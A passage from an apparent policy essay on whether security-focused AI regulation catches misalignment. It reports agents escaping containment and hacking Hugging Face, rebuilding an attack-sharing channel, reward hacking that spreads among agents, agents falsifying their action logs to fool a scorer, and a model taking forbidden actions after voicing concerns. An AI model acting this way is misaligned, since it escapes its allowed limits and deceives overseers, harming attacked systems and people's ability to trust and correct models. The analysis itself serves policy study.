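Better isolation would have stopped this attack, but it might not have changed what the agents were inclined to do. Otto reports that the behavior had formed by May, during earlier work. *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes agents restoring a channel for sharing attacks as they repeatedly compromised OpenAI's own systems. If agents rebuild a channel after losing it, closing it has not removed what led them to use it.

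A study published in November helps explain why so many agents joined. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible checks would be accepted, a third cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's successful cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

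A review that tests one agent at a time could therefore find a model honest but miss what happens when a thousand copies work side by side. The order doesn't mention groups of agents, and the public doesn't know whether the classified benchmark includes them.

### What the authorities asked

The first official responses treated the July attack as a cybersecurity matter. The White House was monitoring the attack, which *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) calls a cybersecurity incident. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The head of FedRAMP, the federal cloud program, addressed companies that are slow to fix their software. Officials then finished the voluntary framework for testing hacking ability that they had begun designing before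 the attack.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models might also have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later responses addressed the models more directly. The SI Force demanded reports of rogue behavior and set a deadline for hiring auditors, and California sued OpenAI.

A security investigator normally asks how the intruder got in, what it took and whether it can return, which are the right questions for Hugging Face. An alignment investigator also asks what the agents were trying to achieve, how training gave them that aim, and which other models share it. After the attack, METR proposed that companies record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

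Its own investigation answered only some of these questions. By agreement with OpenAI, it left out three:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior, and how to correct it

OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information, although METR reported that no important redaction went unexplained. OpenAI was unusually open with the researchers, who stood by their findings. But investigators who depend on invitations have to worry about getting the next one, and the researchers admitted that they had tried to write the report in a way that would not discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

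There is no public sign that a federal agency used a security power to get the missing answers. Officials probably could have tried, for example by demanding information under the Defense Production Act. The government also has people who could have read the results: NIST has searched the records of past agent tests for cheating and had human reviewers confirm each case it reported. But the agencies had no duty to ask. Courts may not fill the gap either, since existing law may not make clear who is liable for a hack by an AI agent (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

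### Models at work inside the lab

The main model in the July attack was not available to OpenAI's customers. METR calls it a "highly-persistent internal model" and could not run it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved.

The order's 30-day window never starts for a model that its developer keeps in-house. In the collection by Rosen and O'Brien, Joe O'Brien writes that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release. They may never release some of them, because release would invite misuse or because the models are more valuable for doing research. O'Brien wants the NSA to test such models whatever the developer plans to do with them.

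AI research is the internal use with the most at stake. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR recently estimated that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk. Mowshowitz, a commentator, agreed with the company's decisions on biology and misalignment risk but strongly disputed this one.

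Suppose a lab uses a model to help train its successor by writing some of the training tasks, grading the results and checking the successor for bad behavior. If the model tends to cheat, it might write tasks that reward cheating or grade the results too generously, even without intending to. The successor then picks up the habit and helps train the next model. By the time a model reaches customers, the problem may have started two or three generations earlier.

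None of this involves unauthorized access, because the lab gave the model its account, data and instructions. Monitoring software would record what looks like diligent research, and a review before release would examine only the last model in the chain.

Some existing powers cover what happens inside a lab, but for other reasons. The Commerce Department's June letter stopped some of Anthropic's staff from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because those employees were foreign. California's SB 53 comes closer, since it makes large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But SB 53 is an AI statute rather than a cybersecurity law, and the state learns only what the developer has assessed.

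### Hacking as a proxy for danger

Defenders of the order can reply that a misaligned model would usually have to hack something before it did serious harm. It would have to get past security controls to switch off its monitors, copy itself to another company's servers or steal money. If it can't, its misalignment doesn't matter much. The July attack supports this argument, because a weaker group of agents would have failed.

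A given tendency to misbehave is also more dangerous in a more capable model. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every frontier model it tested tried to cheat without being prompted to. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. The Decoder reports that AISI warned the consequences could get worse even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because more capable models can find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. A regulator who knew nothing about the tendencies of two models would be right to first examine the one that is better at hacking.

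The repairs that follow the test also help. If a hospital's software supplier fixes a flaw during the 30 days, neither criminals nor rogue agents can exploit it.

This reply shows that the order only partly reduces the danger from misaligned models. A model's hacking ability doesn't show officials whether it is likely to stay within its task or to attack a real software project in the middle of a test, as Mythos 5 did. Hacking ability also fails as a proxy wherever people give a model access, because the model can do a lab's safety research badly, or give a hospital false reports about its own work, without breaking in.

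Companies and agencies are giving AI agents more and more access, partly because the order encourages them to use agents for defense. An agent that patches a power company's software, for example, needs broad permission to change it. O'Brien warns that agents working on federal networks and critical infrastructure bring their own risks, including misalignment.

### Treating a model like an untrustworthy employee

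Security professionals have a better answer for this case because they already plan for insiders. A bank, for example, guards against dishonesty without needing to know any employee's motives. It gives employees only the access their jobs require, keeps records they can't edit, and requires two people to approve a large transfer.

The same approach suits AI agents, whose aims are hard to determine. After its own incident, AISI concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Ordinary care would also have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them.

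Security law could require some of this. Matthew Mittelsteadt, another contributor to the collection by Rosen and O'Brien, proposes that AI agents carry an identity when they deal with critical systems, so that defenders could trace and report bad behavior. Mittelsteadt thinks this would often require only minor changes to existing rules. A power company could then find out within minutes whose agent was changing its settings, even if nobody had sent the agent to attack.

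The comparison with employees fails in a few respects. A dishonest bank clerk fears prison and usually works alone, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated within days of finding one another. Clerks also rarely rewrite security records, but METR found clear signs in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer. The researchers found no attempt to deceive humans in this way, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

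Containment also costs money, and each restriction makes an agent less convenient and less useful to customers, who pay for agents that can send email, buy things and run software. Developers therefore have a reason to loosen the restrictions as soon as nothing seems to be going wrong.

This is the most persuasive reply to the blind-spot argument, because good containment would have stopped most of the known incidents regardless of the models' goals. But it is more a defense of security practice than of current law. No federal security statute requires a lab to contain the agents it runs on its own computers, and the June order's rules on insider risk protect a developer's model while the government has it.

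### Widening the word "security"

The last reply is that officials can define "security" as broadly as they need to. If a hacking test misses misalignment, the NSA could add a test for it. Bearman similarly proposes thresholds for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and for models that speed up AI research.

Political scientists have studied what happens when leaders widen the meaning of "security". *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts this. Leaders can then take measures that people would normally resist, such as keeping secrets or skipping debate. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called this process securitization and thought it was sometimes unavoidable, but they generally preferred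 to deal with problems through ordinary politics, where more people have a say.

The theory fits the events of 2026 fairly well. After Mythos Preview appeared, an administration that had opposed AI regulation began to discuss licensing, and two months later it took two products off the market by private letter. The fit is imperfect because most of the administration's measures were voluntary. Calling something a security matter makes emergency measures easier to justify but doesn't make them inevitable. Whether the label does more good than harm depends on the risk.

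**Biological weapons** would be easy to bring under the order, because there is an adversary, secrecy protects people, and the government already restricts dangerous pathogens. CAISI tests models for this danger, so officials would only need to add a second benchmark. Choosing the threshold would be harder. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished a task about bacteria-infecting viruses in 16 hours. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this result was below Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

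Security agencies are only partly suited to testing for misalignment. They understand containment, and they can keep test questions secret, which helps keep the questions out of training data. But the results are most useful when published. The flaws that AISI found in Mythos 5 also appeared in other companies' models, so researchers at every lab needed to read about them. If the NSA had found the flaws and classified them, other labs might have kept training models with the same flaws. A security test widened to cover misalignment would work best if a civilian body published its findings about behavior and kept only the details of attacks secret.

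**Manipulation** by a foreign government that uses chatbots to spread false stories is a sensible thing for intelligence agencies to track, but they are a poor choice for handling a company whose chatbot manipulates its own customers. Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 30.7 percent in Gray Swan's test for "dark patterns", which are tricks that steer users against their own interests. Consumer protection agencies deal with this kind of conduct in public. A security agency that decided in secret which messages were manipulative would soon be judging citizens' political speech.

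**Job loss** involves no attacker. Each employer that replaces workers with a model acts lawfully, and no test of the model would reveal the total effect. The usual remedies are unemployment benefits, taxes and retraining, which need money from Congress and agreement about who should pay. Calling unemployment a national security threat might get it more attention, but the NSA has no way to help people who lose their jobs. An export control would keep the model from foreigners, but American employers could still use it.

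**Concentration of power** fits worst, because the people to worry about may include the officials in charge. A president who controlled the most capable models, or decided which companies could have them, would have an unusual advantage over rivals. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would help, but if officials treated concentrated power as one more security problem, they would give the same agencies more authority and more reason for secrecy, making it harder for Congress, courts and journalists to find out how the agencies were using that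 authority.
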